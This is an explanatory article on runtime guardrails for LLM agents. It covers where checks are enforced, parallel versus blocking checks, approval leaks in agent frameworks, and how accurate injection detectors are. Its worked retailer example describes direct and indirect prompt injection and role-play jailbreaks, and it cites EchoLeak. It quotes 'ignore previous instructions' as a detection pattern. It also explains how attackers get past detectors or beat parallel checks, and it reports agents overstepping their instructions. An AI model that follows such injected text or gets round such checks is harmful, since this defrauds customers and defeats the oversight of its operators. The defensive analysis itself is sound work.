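# Runtime guardrails for LLM agents: shared enforcement and per-application checks

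## What is a guardrail, and where can it be enforced?

A guardrail is a test that software applies to an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is running, and it can block, alter or flag whatever fails. Training can also make a language model less likely to do harm, but it does so by changing the model, which a guardrail leaves as it is. In *guardrails*, a reference entry for Python programmers, Pozo Ramos lists input filters, output validation, lists of permitted tools and human approval prompts among the common kinds. Guardrails can be enforced in one application's code or across a platform or a whole organisation, and they lower risk without guaranteeing safety.

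Deciding where to put guardrails is harder for a model that can act than for one that only writes. A retailer might have twelve AI features, including a support agent that reads customer e-mail, looks up orders and issues refunds. A refund to the wrong card is much harder to reverse than a bad product description from another feature, which someone can correct the next morning.

### One run of the support agent

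A customer writes in a retailer's support chat that the kettle in her last order arrived cracked, that she emailed about it on Monday, and that she wants her $38 back. The harness, the ordinary software around the language model, combines her message with the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all three to the model in the first model call.

The model only returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. To act, it returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The first tool call here is a search of the mailbox for this customer's messages. The harness runs the function and adds the tool result, Monday's e-mail, to the context. The next model call returns a request to look up the order, and the one after that returns a request to refund $38 to the card on file. When the model returns plain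 text instead of a tool call, the harness passes that text to the customer as the final answer and the run ends.

An agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop, executing the tool calls the model proposes and feeding the results back. Definitions vary slightly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) also requires multi-step planning and some updating of state or memory, which the support agent has in a modest form. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is more useful here, between retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The support agent's mailbox search and order lookup are retrieval tools, and its refund tool is an execution tool.

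An attacker could use any text that enters the loop. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker puts it into the user's own input, for instance by typing into the chat a fake system notice that this account qualifies for refunds without a return. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. For example, Monday's e-mail might include a forwarded message that claims to come from the courier and contains a line of white text directing any refund to a different card. The customer may not have noticed that line. The harness fetches the e-mail as a tool result, which puts the attacker's line in the same context as the retailer's instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a real indirect attack, EchoLeak, in which a malicious document inside a company e-mail caused an assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker's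 server without any action by the user.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a customer might use role-play to get the support agent to write abuse under the retailer's name. A single chat message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the user is always the adversary in a jailbreak and is often the victim of an indirect injection.

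Research has concentrated on this input side. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with weaknesses in an agent's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while only 4.7% dealt with weaknesses in its actions, such as tool misuse. A good deal of work from 2026 does address tool calls, but the earlier imbalance helps explain why many people still think of a guardrail as a text filter.

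### The detector and the enforcement point

A guardrail has two parts, a detector and an enforcement point. The detector produces a verdict using a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model. The enforcement point is the place in the system where that verdict takes effect. Products often bundle the two, so someone who buys a good detector can easily assume that enforcement comes with it.

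Even a perfect prompt injection detector would not stop the attack if the retailer attached it only to the chat window. The customer's message is innocent, so it would pass. The courier's hidden line would arrive later in a tool result, which the harness never submits to the detector, and the refund would go to the attacker's card.

If the same perfect detector checks the final answer instead, it flags the sentence announcing a refund to an unfamiliar card and the harness withholds that sentence, but the money has already been sent. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which proposes a defence framework for agents, describes the output check as the final enforcement point before a response reaches the user, able to stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. That is correct for responses, but an output check cannot stop a payment made one step earlier.

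Toyoda, Leung and U's *guardscope* (2026), a framework for measuring what runtime controls cover, states the general rule that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. It counts an action as "checked" if the action crossed an enforcement point, even though the detector there may have judged it wrongly.

Several widely used guardrails were first built for conversations. Llama Guard is a model that classifies a chatbot's input and output, and NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for programming checks into a dialogue. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) contrasts both with a check that runs after the model chooses an action and before the action changes a system. The support agent's refund needs this kind of check. The two kinds differ in what they assess as well as when they run. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard classifies a command that deletes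 an entire disk based on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags. If the customer writes "ignore my previous message, it was the blue kettle", her wording resembles a textbook injection, and an overly sensitive detector will stop her refund. A false negative is a harmful item that the detector passes. If the forwarded message had said, worded as company policy, that refunds for transit damage go to the courier's claims card, a detector looking for suspicious commands might well have passed it. Kim and colleagues attribute false positives partly to limited accuracy but more to the blurred line between safe and unsafe instructions. They also note that attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it.

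If an action never reaches the enforcement point, the detector gives no verdict on it, so the action counts as neither a false positive nor a false negative. A detector can therefore have very low error rates in testing while the agent issues refunds through a route that nobody connected to the detector.

### Shared runtimes and checks inside one feature

The retailer could write a separate set of checks for each of its twelve features, or it could use a shared runtime. A shared runtime is a component that many applications pass through and that applies checks for all of them.

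The simplest form of shared enforcement is a common agent runner or library, where a platform team writes one harness and all twelve features import it. The check runs inside each feature's own process when the harness dispatches a tool call, and Toyoda and colleagues find that it can inspect the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the session. However, a shared library does not necessarily include guardrails. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for building agents, offer hooks where a developer can attach a check, but *AgentTrust* reports that they ship no built-in safety rules.

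A gateway is a proxy between applications and their models or tool servers that can inspect and refuse traffic. Examples are Agentgateway, Envoy AI Gateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. When the support agent sends the refund request over the network, the gateway reads it before forwarding or refusing it. Because the gateway is a separate process, a bug in the support agent's code cannot change the gateway's rules. But the gateway handles only the traffic routed through it, and an agent may be able to act in other ways, such as through a tool server that the harness starts on the same machine.

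Cloud platforms apply equivalent checks inside their own services. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Microsoft Foundry runs guardrails at the tool-call and tool-response steps of its agent service, while Agent 365 routes calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy on each call. Calls to an unregistered tool server would presumably not go through the gateway.

Guardrails can also be enforced lower down, in the operating system or on the host machine. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host, so coverage does not depend on which interface the agent uses, whereas a monitor in the tool dispatcher receives only the actions that the agent declares. An operating-system check can observe a file opening or a network connection, but Toyoda and colleagues point out that the tool and session behind that event can no longer be identified at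 that level. For example, knowing only that the agent connected to the payment server is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular customer should get $38.

A per-application check is code that a team writes and maintains within a single feature. In the support agent, the refund function might confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, that the parcel was delivered, and that the amount does not exceed the price paid minus any earlier refunds. This takes a few lines of code and some database queries. A gateway could apply the same rule, but only if it received the same facts. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, requires the application to define its tools and their effects, classify its data sources and control how approvals are issued. A monitor will not enforce the limit on refunds if the retailer forgets to include it in the rules.

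Toyoda and colleagues sort controls by position and not by owner. Ownership mostly follows from position, however, since whoever deploys a process can usually also remove what runs inside it. In a company with a central platform team and separate feature teams, the likely division is this:

| Where the check lives | Who owns it | Who changes it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common runner or library | Platform team | Platform team publishes a new version; each feature team decides when to adopt it | Platform team, or a feature team that changes a setting or calls the model without the runner |
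| Gateway | Platform or security team | The same team, for all features at once | The same team; a feature team can only route around it, if the network permits |
| Cloud platform | The provider owns the mechanism, the retailer's administrators own the settings | The provider updates detectors, the administrators update policy | The administrators, or the provider by withdrawing the service |
| Refund function | Support agent's team | The same team, in an ordinary code release | The same team, possibly without anyone else noticing |

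Each feature team partly controls whether a shared library's guardrails run, even though the library looks like central control on an architecture diagram. For example, a retailer that publishes a safe runner may count twelve features as protected when only nine are, because two use an old version and one never adopted it.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives a much older account of what an enforcement point must be like. Anderson was reporting to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs, so keeping outsiders out would not be enough. An agent under prompt injection resembles that user fairly closely, because it holds valid credentials for the refund system and someone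 else is steering it.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user is allowed to do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on the verdicts of a mechanism that an attacker can alter.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards themselves.
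- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise there is no way to establish that it works in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but not when the operating system was doing work on that program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson cited the number of successful break-ins as evidence that the system was not tamper-proof.

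Recent designs for agents claim these properties directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy for tool calls that runs in a separate process from the model, applies four layers of fixed rules that a developer can test one at a time, and provides the only path to the tools. The last property depends on the deployment the paper assumes, so whoever installs the proxy has to ensure it. *Agenra* goes further on verification by providing machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core, but it also assumes that nobody can modify the monitor or the route calls take to it.

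The size requirement rules out a lot of what people sell as guardrails. *Persona Guardrail* uses a language model with 30 billion parameters as its detector, which no one can test exhaustively. Anderson's standard can still apply to the enforcement point and to simple rules, such as a cap on refunds. A model-based detector can still be useful if the enforcement point acts on its output, but that output can be wrong.

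In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement that the monitor always be invoked into a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every relevant action must pass through an enforcement point that cannot be bypassed. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also advised designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. For example, if the support agent checks at the start of a chat that an order qualifies for a refund and relies on that result twenty minutes later, a colleague in the call centre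 may have refunded the order in the meantime.

In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, partly because it has to satisfy every one of them. This is an argument against shared runtimes. If a function could go in either the shared supervisor program or a library, they prefer the library, so that a dissatisfied user can replace the function or not use it. That is sensible advice for most software, but the purpose of putting a refund check in a gateway is to make it mandatory.

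## At which points in an agent's run should the checks sit?

The harness can pause a run to wait for a check's verdict at four points: before a model call, before a tool call executes, after a tool returns but before its result enters the context, and before the final answer goes to the customer. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, points out that a guardrail's place in the agent's loop determines how much of the conversation it can inspect and how far it can intervene in an attack.

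Vendors give these boundaries different names. Microsoft supports checks at all four for agents built in its Foundry service, although the two around tools are still previews. Microsoft also publishes the Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing one policy that works across many agent frameworks. It defines eight points, six at the four boundaries and two at start-up and shutdown. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documentation describes guardrails for an agent's input, output and tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript.

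| Boundary | Microsoft Foundry | Agent Control Specification | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model call | User input | `input`, `pre_model_call` | Input guardrail |
| Before a tool call executes | Tool call | `post_model_call`, `pre_tool_call` | Input tool guardrail |
| After a tool returns | Tool response | `post_tool_call` | Output tool guardrail |
| Before the final answer | Output | `output` | Output guardrail |

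### Before a model call

A check at the start of the run can inspect the customer's message, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The agent has done nothing yet, so no harm needs undoing. This is a good point to catch attacks that arrive in the chat itself, such as the fake system notice about refunds without a return, or the role-play meant to make the agent write abuse.

When the user's message arrives, the agent has not yet fetched Monday's e-mail, so a check on that message cannot catch the courier's hidden line. The support agent makes four model calls in the kettle run, and the e-mail is in the context from the second call onwards. A check at this boundary will therefore receive the e-mail only if it runs before every model call and covers the whole context. In the Agent Control Specification, `input` covers the user's message, and `pre_model_call` covers everything the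 harness is about to send to the model. Foundry's user-input point and the SDK's input guardrail cover only what the user sent.

Checking the whole context at each call means scanning the same text repeatedly. By the fourth call, the context holds the retailer's instructions, the chat, an e-mail, an order record and a refund receipt. A detector has to find one bad line in all of that, and the retailer's instructions are full of commands that would look suspicious in an e-mail. The refund has also already gone out by then, so a check at that call can't prevent it.

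### Before a tool call executes

At this point, the model has requested a tool call and the harness has not yet acted on it. A check can inspect the tool's name and arguments, which for a refund would be the order number, the amount and the card. It can't keep the attacker's text away from the model, which has already read it and may have followed it. But this is the last point at which a check can stop the refund before the money leaves the retailer's account.

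A simple rule can compare the card in the request with the card used to pay for the order, and refuse the request if they differ. The rule works the same way whether the wrong card came from a hidden line in an e-mail, a message in the chat or a mistake by the model. Microsoft gives a similar example for the Agent Control Specification, in which an e-mail agent must not write to anyone outside the company. The policy reads the recipient's address from the tool's arguments and denies the call before the mail tool runs.

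Text classifiers are less useful at this boundary. Microsoft's example of a tool-call control in Foundry scans the arguments for hateful content, but a request to send $38 to a card contains none. The request also contains no suspicious instruction, because the injection is in the e-mail and the arguments contain only its result.

Sometimes the arguments are not enough to judge a tool call. Microsoft describes a Slack credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The Agent Control Specification therefore gives the policy both the arguments and a snapshot of the session, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals. The specification keeps no state between checks, so the policy cannot account for an earlier refund if the harness leaves it out of the snapshot.

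For agents that do security testing, OpenAI recommends giving a reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it. This sounds like the opposite advice, and which is better probably depends on the detector. A fixed rule can use every fact the harness can supply, because an attacker's e-mail can't persuade it. If the reviewer is a second language model, giving it the whole conversation includes the attacker's text, which may mislead it just as it misled the first model.

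### After a tool returns

The earliest useful point to check for an indirect injection is after the mailbox search has returned Monday's e-mail to the harness and before the model reads it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, calls a check at this point a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate" and counts e-mail bodies and tool responses among the channels an attacker may control.

The check can inspect the full text, including the white line that the customer never noticed. The harness can also pass it the name of the tool that returned the text, which is an advantage over scanning the whole context. An order lookup should return dates and prices, and an e-mail from outside the company should not specify where refunds go. The check can therefore treat a sentence in a mailbox result as suspicious even if it would be normal in the retailer's instructions.

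A check on a tool's output runs too late to prevent whatever the tool did. That hardly matters for a mailbox search, but a refund has already been issued by then. The SDK's output tool guardrail can replace the refund receipt with a rejection message, but this could make things worse, since the model may well respond by calling the refund tool again.

Products differ in what happens to the run after a check flags a tool result. Microsoft says that in Foundry the agent stops immediately and the flagged content stays out of its memory. OpenAI's Python SDK, according to its guide, also lets the developer replace the result with a message and continue the run. Continuing would suit the kettle claim better, because the agent would lose Monday's e-mail but still have the customer's chat message and the order record, which are enough to refund $38 to the card on file. Stopping is more cautious,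 but one bad line in a forwarded message could then end an honest customer's claim.

A check on tool results works only when its detector recognises the attack, and detectors miss many of the subtler ones. The refund rule only compares two cards, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack, and the retailer should probably build it first. The mailbox check should come next, because an injected e-mail can do damage that the refund rule doesn't cover, such as changing what the agent tells the customer.

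### Before the final answer

A check at the end of the run can inspect the complete answer and compare it with what the agent did. Every tool call has finished by then, so the check can only protect the reader. It could block an abusive answer produced by a role-play jailbreak, or one that includes another customer's address. It could also catch a mistake that involves no attacker, such as an agent announcing a refund it never issued.

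Many chat products stream the answer, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. A detector that needs the complete answer can only check it after the model finishes, when the customer has already read most of it. If the answer includes another customer's address, the page can delete the text, but the customer may already have taken a screenshot.

TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed responses, so a developer who wants them has to turn streaming off. TrueFoundry also recommends turning it off for any step in which the model's output feeds a tool, which is sensible because nobody reads that output as it is generated.

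OpenAI's Python guide explains that the Agents SDK runs output guardrails only after the agent has finished. The web page *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* reports that in version 0.11.1 the guardrails run after the text has streamed out, and that the project closed an issue about this as "not planned". This evidence is weak, because the page has no named author and relies on a reading of the source code, but it fits the order of events that OpenAI documents.

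One remedy is to hold back the whole answer until the check finishes. Another is to release it in checked pieces, which shortens the wait but means the detector checks each piece without the text that follows. For example, "We will refund you in full" looks unconditional until the next piece adds "once the parcel comes back". The support agent's answers are a few sentences long, so holding back the whole answer would add very little to the customer's wait.

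### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the next step starts, while a parallel check runs alongside that step. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel by default, but developers can make them blocking. According to OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript SDK, the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools when a parallel guardrail trips. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait for the check. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, describes the same default in its comparison of the two products.

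The default is meant to save time. When a GitHub user, rach (2025), asked why the agent starts before the guardrail has finished, a maintainer replied that if the guardrail passes, the agent has already made progress. The maintainer suggested at the time that anyone who wanted the check to come first could run it in ordinary code before starting the agent.

Developers can easily get the wrong setting by accident when they copy example code. OpenAI's JavaScript and Python guides both illustrate input guardrails with a customer support agent that should refuse to do maths homework. The JavaScript code sets the guardrail to blocking, but the Python code leaves the setting out, so the guardrail runs in parallel.

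In a hypothetical run, the harness starts a parallel check and the first model call at the same moment. The check takes 400 ms, but the model returns a tool call after 250 ms and the harness executes it immediately, 150 ms before the check finishes. This does little harm if the tool searches a mailbox, but if it issues a refund, the check can correctly detect an attack too late to prevent it.

In the kettle run, the refund comes only after the third model call, so a 400 ms check would usually finish in time. But an attacker could shorten the run by sending a chat message that supplies an order number and tells the agent to skip the lookups, which could make the refund the first tool call.

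With a blocking check, the tool in this example could start no earlier than 650 ms, 400 ms later than with no check. Alternatively, the harness can start the model call immediately but make execution tools wait for the check's result. The refund then goes out at 400 ms, a delay of 150 ms. If the input fails the check, the early model call wastes only some tokens. In the Agents SDK, a developer could build this by having the refund tool's own guardrail wait for the input guardrail's result.

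Vendors do not always describe timing clearly. On one page, TrueFoundry says both that input guardrails always run before the request goes to the model and that input validation runs in parallel with that request. A retailer buying the gateway would have to test which happens.

One user of version 0.1.0 of the Python SDK reported a more serious problem. The input guardrail raised its exception as it should, but the traces showed tools executing afterwards. This single report about an early version does not establish the cause, though a failure to cancel running tools is a plausible one. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested version 0.17.7 and found that cancelling a run did not stop a tool already running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. The tool's action went through even though the caller observed the cancellation. Although Khan tested cancellation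 in general, not guardrails, a parallel guardrail that trips late depends on the same ability to interrupt work in progress.

### Scope rules in the Agents SDK

A guardrail in the Agents SDK does not necessarily run at every boundary of its type. OpenAI's current documentation gives three rules:

- An input guardrail has an effect only if its agent comes first in the workflow.
- An output guardrail has an effect only if its agent gives the final answer.
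- A tool guardrail covers only those function tools to which the developer attached it.

These rules matter when one agent passes a conversation to another, which the SDK calls a handoff. Suppose the retailer splits its support agent into a reception agent, which reads the customer's message, and a refund agent, which handles the refund cases passed to it and writes the answer. If the refund team attaches an input guardrail to its own agent, the guardrail never runs, because the refund agent is never the first agent. An output guardrail on the reception agent would not run in these cases either, because the refund agent writes the final answer.

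OpenAI explains in its language guides that different agents usually need different guardrails, so it makes sense to define each guardrail next to its agent. This makes the code easier to read, but it also means that a guardrail can appear in an agent's definition without affecting most of that agent's work.

Tool guardrails do not depend on which agent comes first or last. They run each time the agent calls the tool, before and after execution. But they cover only custom function tools, meaning functions that the developer wrote and registered with the SDK. OpenAI's Python guide excludes several other things an agent can do:

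- handoffs to another agent
- tools that OpenAI hosts, including web search, file search, the code interpreter and hosted connections to outside tool servers
- built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or apply changes to files

An agent that another agent calls as a tool has no direct setting for tool guardrails either. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's JavaScript guide lists the same exclusions and adds that a handoff looks like a function tool to the model but takes a different route through the SDK.

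The refund function is custom code, so a tool guardrail can protect it. But if the retailer connects the mailbox search through a hosted tool server, the SDK's tool guardrails will not run on the e-mails it returns, and the retailer will need to check them somewhere else. For workflows in which one agent manages others, OpenAI advises developers not to rely only on agent-level guardrails, and to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

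### How much time the checks take

The delay from checking every boundary grows with the number of tool steps. Suppose a customer complains about several orders and the agent needs eight tool steps to sort them out. A blocking check before and after each step makes 16 checks, and one input check and one output check bring the total to 18. At 100 ms per check, the customer waits an extra 1.8 seconds.

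The figure of 100 ms is realistic for a cloud classifier. Microsoft says Foundry adds roughly 50 to 100 ms at each intervention point, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls. At that rate, the checks in this run would take 0.9 to 1.8 seconds in total. The kettle run, with three tool steps, would need eight checks, which would take at most 0.8 seconds.

In customer-service conversations that Khan ran with GPT-4o, the median conversation took about 38 seconds, so 1.8 seconds of checking would have added less than 5%. The 1.8 seconds is the total when everything happens in sequence. If the model requests two lookups in the same turn, the harness can check both at once.

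If each check took 400 ms, as a second language model easily might, the 18 checks would add 7.2 seconds, and the retailer would soon want to remove a few. It would be better to replace some with rules first. If the eight checks before tool calls were rules that took 1 ms each, and the other ten checks took 100 ms each, the total would be about one second. After that, the retailer could consider dropping detectors on results from its own systems, such as refund receipts. Order records are riskier because they may include delivery notes that customers type, and an attacker can write in those.

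### Actions that run while a person decides

The retailer may want a member of staff to decide on large or unusual refunds. Pausing for approval is a blocking check with a person as the detector. In the Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. According to OpenAI, when the model requests that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a state that the application can save. Once someone approves or rejects the request, possibly hours later, the same run continues from that state.

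Khan tested whether people who click "reject" are right to assume that nothing happened while the request was pending. The study, a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines approval, cancellation and timeout controls, but not injection detectors.

Khan wrote small test programs for six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The programs used no language model because Khan was testing how each framework carries out a given plan. In the main test, one branch of a workflow asked for approval while a sibling branch, scheduled in the same step, performed an action that added a line to a log. Khan defined failure in advance as the action appearing in the log while the run was still waiting for a decision.

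All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action failed the test. The pause stops its own branch, but the sibling branch keeps running, which Khan calls a sibling leak. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause of this kind to test. LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so the five failures come from four independent designs.

Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above $25. The customer asks for $38 for the kettle and $6 for delivery, and the model requests both refunds in the same turn. The $38 refund waits for a member of staff, while the $6 refund goes out immediately. If the staff member then decides the whole claim is fraudulent, rejecting the $38 refund will not bring back the $6.

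The leak is limited, since the refund that needs approval does wait in this example. The risk comes from actions that can run in parallel with the approval, including a refund that a developer has mistakenly placed on a parallel branch instead of after the approval. Khan tested this on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. A developer can therefore prevent much of the leak by making every consequential action depend on the approval.

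Khan then used live models to find out how often they request the combination of calls that causes a leak. Four models each attempted three tasks 100 times in LangGraph, and 215 of the 1,200 runs leaked:

| Model | Runs that leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 9% |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 of 300 | 0% |

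The overall rate of 18% is a poor guide to the rate in production, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to cause leaks. The test workflow also put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a leak was almost certain whenever a model requested that action together with another call, and one occurred every time. The runs therefore measure how often models combine calls in this way.

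Models seem less likely to combine a consequential action with a harmless lookup when the tasks are less artificial. Khan also examined 431 tool-using turns from τ-bench, a public benchmark of retail and airline customer service. In 71 of them, a model requested an action that would warrant approval, and it never combined that action with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did request two consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any. Retail tasks often provide an opportunity to do this, since the benchmark's own solutions to 45 of its 115 retail tasks involve at least two consequential actions.

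An attacker can make the combination much more likely. In another test, Khan gave a support agent a ticket containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The approval and the refund were again on separate branches of the workflow, and all 121 refunds went out during the pause.

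Resuming a run can also repeat an action. When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, the framework reruns the paused step from the beginning. If that step issued a $38 refund before asking for approval, the customer receives the refund twice. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and did not repeat the action. The OpenAI Agents SDK also does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, since it could not enforce the limit.

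To fix this, Khan proposes SoundGate, a small separate program that controls when each action may go ahead. The developer wraps every consequential tool in about 20 lines of code, which submit the action to SoundGate and perform it only once SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and keeps refusing it after a rejection. It also refuses repeats of an action it has already released and anything from a cancelled run. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through it, none leaked. In a separate test of 20 customer-service conversations, it blocked no legitimate action and added a median of 1.1 ms to each.

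Developers have to choose the identifier for each action carefully. An identifier based on the order number, such as `refund:{order_id}`, prevents a double refund when a step repeats, but it would also make SoundGate block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

SoundGate controls only the actions that tools submit to it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions go ahead unchecked unless the operating system blocks them. Unchecked actions violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Khan designed both the gate and most of the tests it passed, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence than another thousand runs by Khan.

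The retailer may not need a separate gate to prevent sibling leaks. Its harness could run consequential actions one at a time and start none while an approval is pending. Khan recognises this as a legitimate design, although none of the tested frameworks uses it. Such actions could no longer run in parallel, but this would make little difference for an agent whose only execution tool issues refunds.

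## How much do prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors catch?

Good detectors catch more than half of known prompt injections, but an attacker who can keep trying gets past most of these detectors. They also flag some harmless text. Nearly all of a retailer's traffic is harmless, so even a detector that rarely makes this mistake can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

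The simplest detector is a fixed rule that searches text for a pattern, such as "ignore previous instructions". It takes a few milliseconds at most and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the attack. *AgentTrust*, which applies fixed rules to an agent's commands, tries to undo nine kinds of disguise before matching. It reports 96.7% correct verdicts on 630 test scenarios, but only after the rules were patched, so the score doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar attacks.

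A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each new text and treats any score above a chosen threshold as an attack. PromptGuard 2 is the classifier in LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source guardrails that Meta also uses in its own products. PromptGuard 2 checks users' messages and tool results. On a data-centre GPU, it classifies 512 tokens (roughly a page of text) in 92 ms, and a smaller version takes 19 ms. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. The previous version also looked for subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it didn't know what the user had asked for.

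Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests three released detectors, setting each one's threshold at the score that only 1% of a sample of harmless prompts exceed. This gives a 1% false-positive rate on that sample, but the rate could be very different on the retailer's e-mails, which contain order tables and forwarded courier notices.

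A second language model can also act as a judge. LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. If the customer wants $38 back on her card and the agent prepares to refund a different card, the judge can detect the mismatch even if the e-mail that caused it contains no suspicious wording. Each check requires a call to a large model. Using a separate call seems to help, because *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one but follow the same injection while carrying out a task.

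A judge's verdict depends heavily on how the developer words its instructions. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave one small model four sets of instructions, and it caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections depending on the set. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset, which would make it useless for an agent that reads a mailbox.

A deterministic policy on tool names and arguments, such as the refund rule that compares two cards, tests a few structured values against fixed conditions and runs about as fast as a fixed text rule. But someone has to write a policy for each dangerous tool, and these policies can't check anything that nobody has reduced to a rule, such as whether the agent's reply misleads the customer.

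Products often combine several kinds of detectors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that lets it work without asking for approval at every step. Anthropic describes two detectors in this mode. One scans tool results before they enter the context and, if a result looks like an injection, adds a warning to treat it as suspect. The other is a language model that evaluates actions before they execute.

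The published figures for the second detector vary a lot. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary source, reports Anthropic's own results, in which the detector raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. It also reports a stress test built around risky maintenance jobs, such as deleting code branches, in which auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Both tests concern an overeager agent, not an attacker. BestHub's breakdown implies that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the detector, because auto mode allows some actions without running it, including file edits inside the project folder. A better model in the detector would not have stopped those 51.

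### Results on known attacks

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks with attacks planted in the tool results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested them on recordings of earlier runs, all with the same style of attack. They counted an attack as prevented if either detector flagged the run at any point, so a flag raised after a refund had gone out would count as a success.

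Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, found much lower detection rates across 18 datasets. PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and 49% of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts. Meta had tested PromptGuard 2 on a private set of English jailbreaks and reported a 97.5% detection rate with 1% false alarms. Another open detector, from Protect AI, caught only 8% of indirect injections. A third, from Deepset, caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

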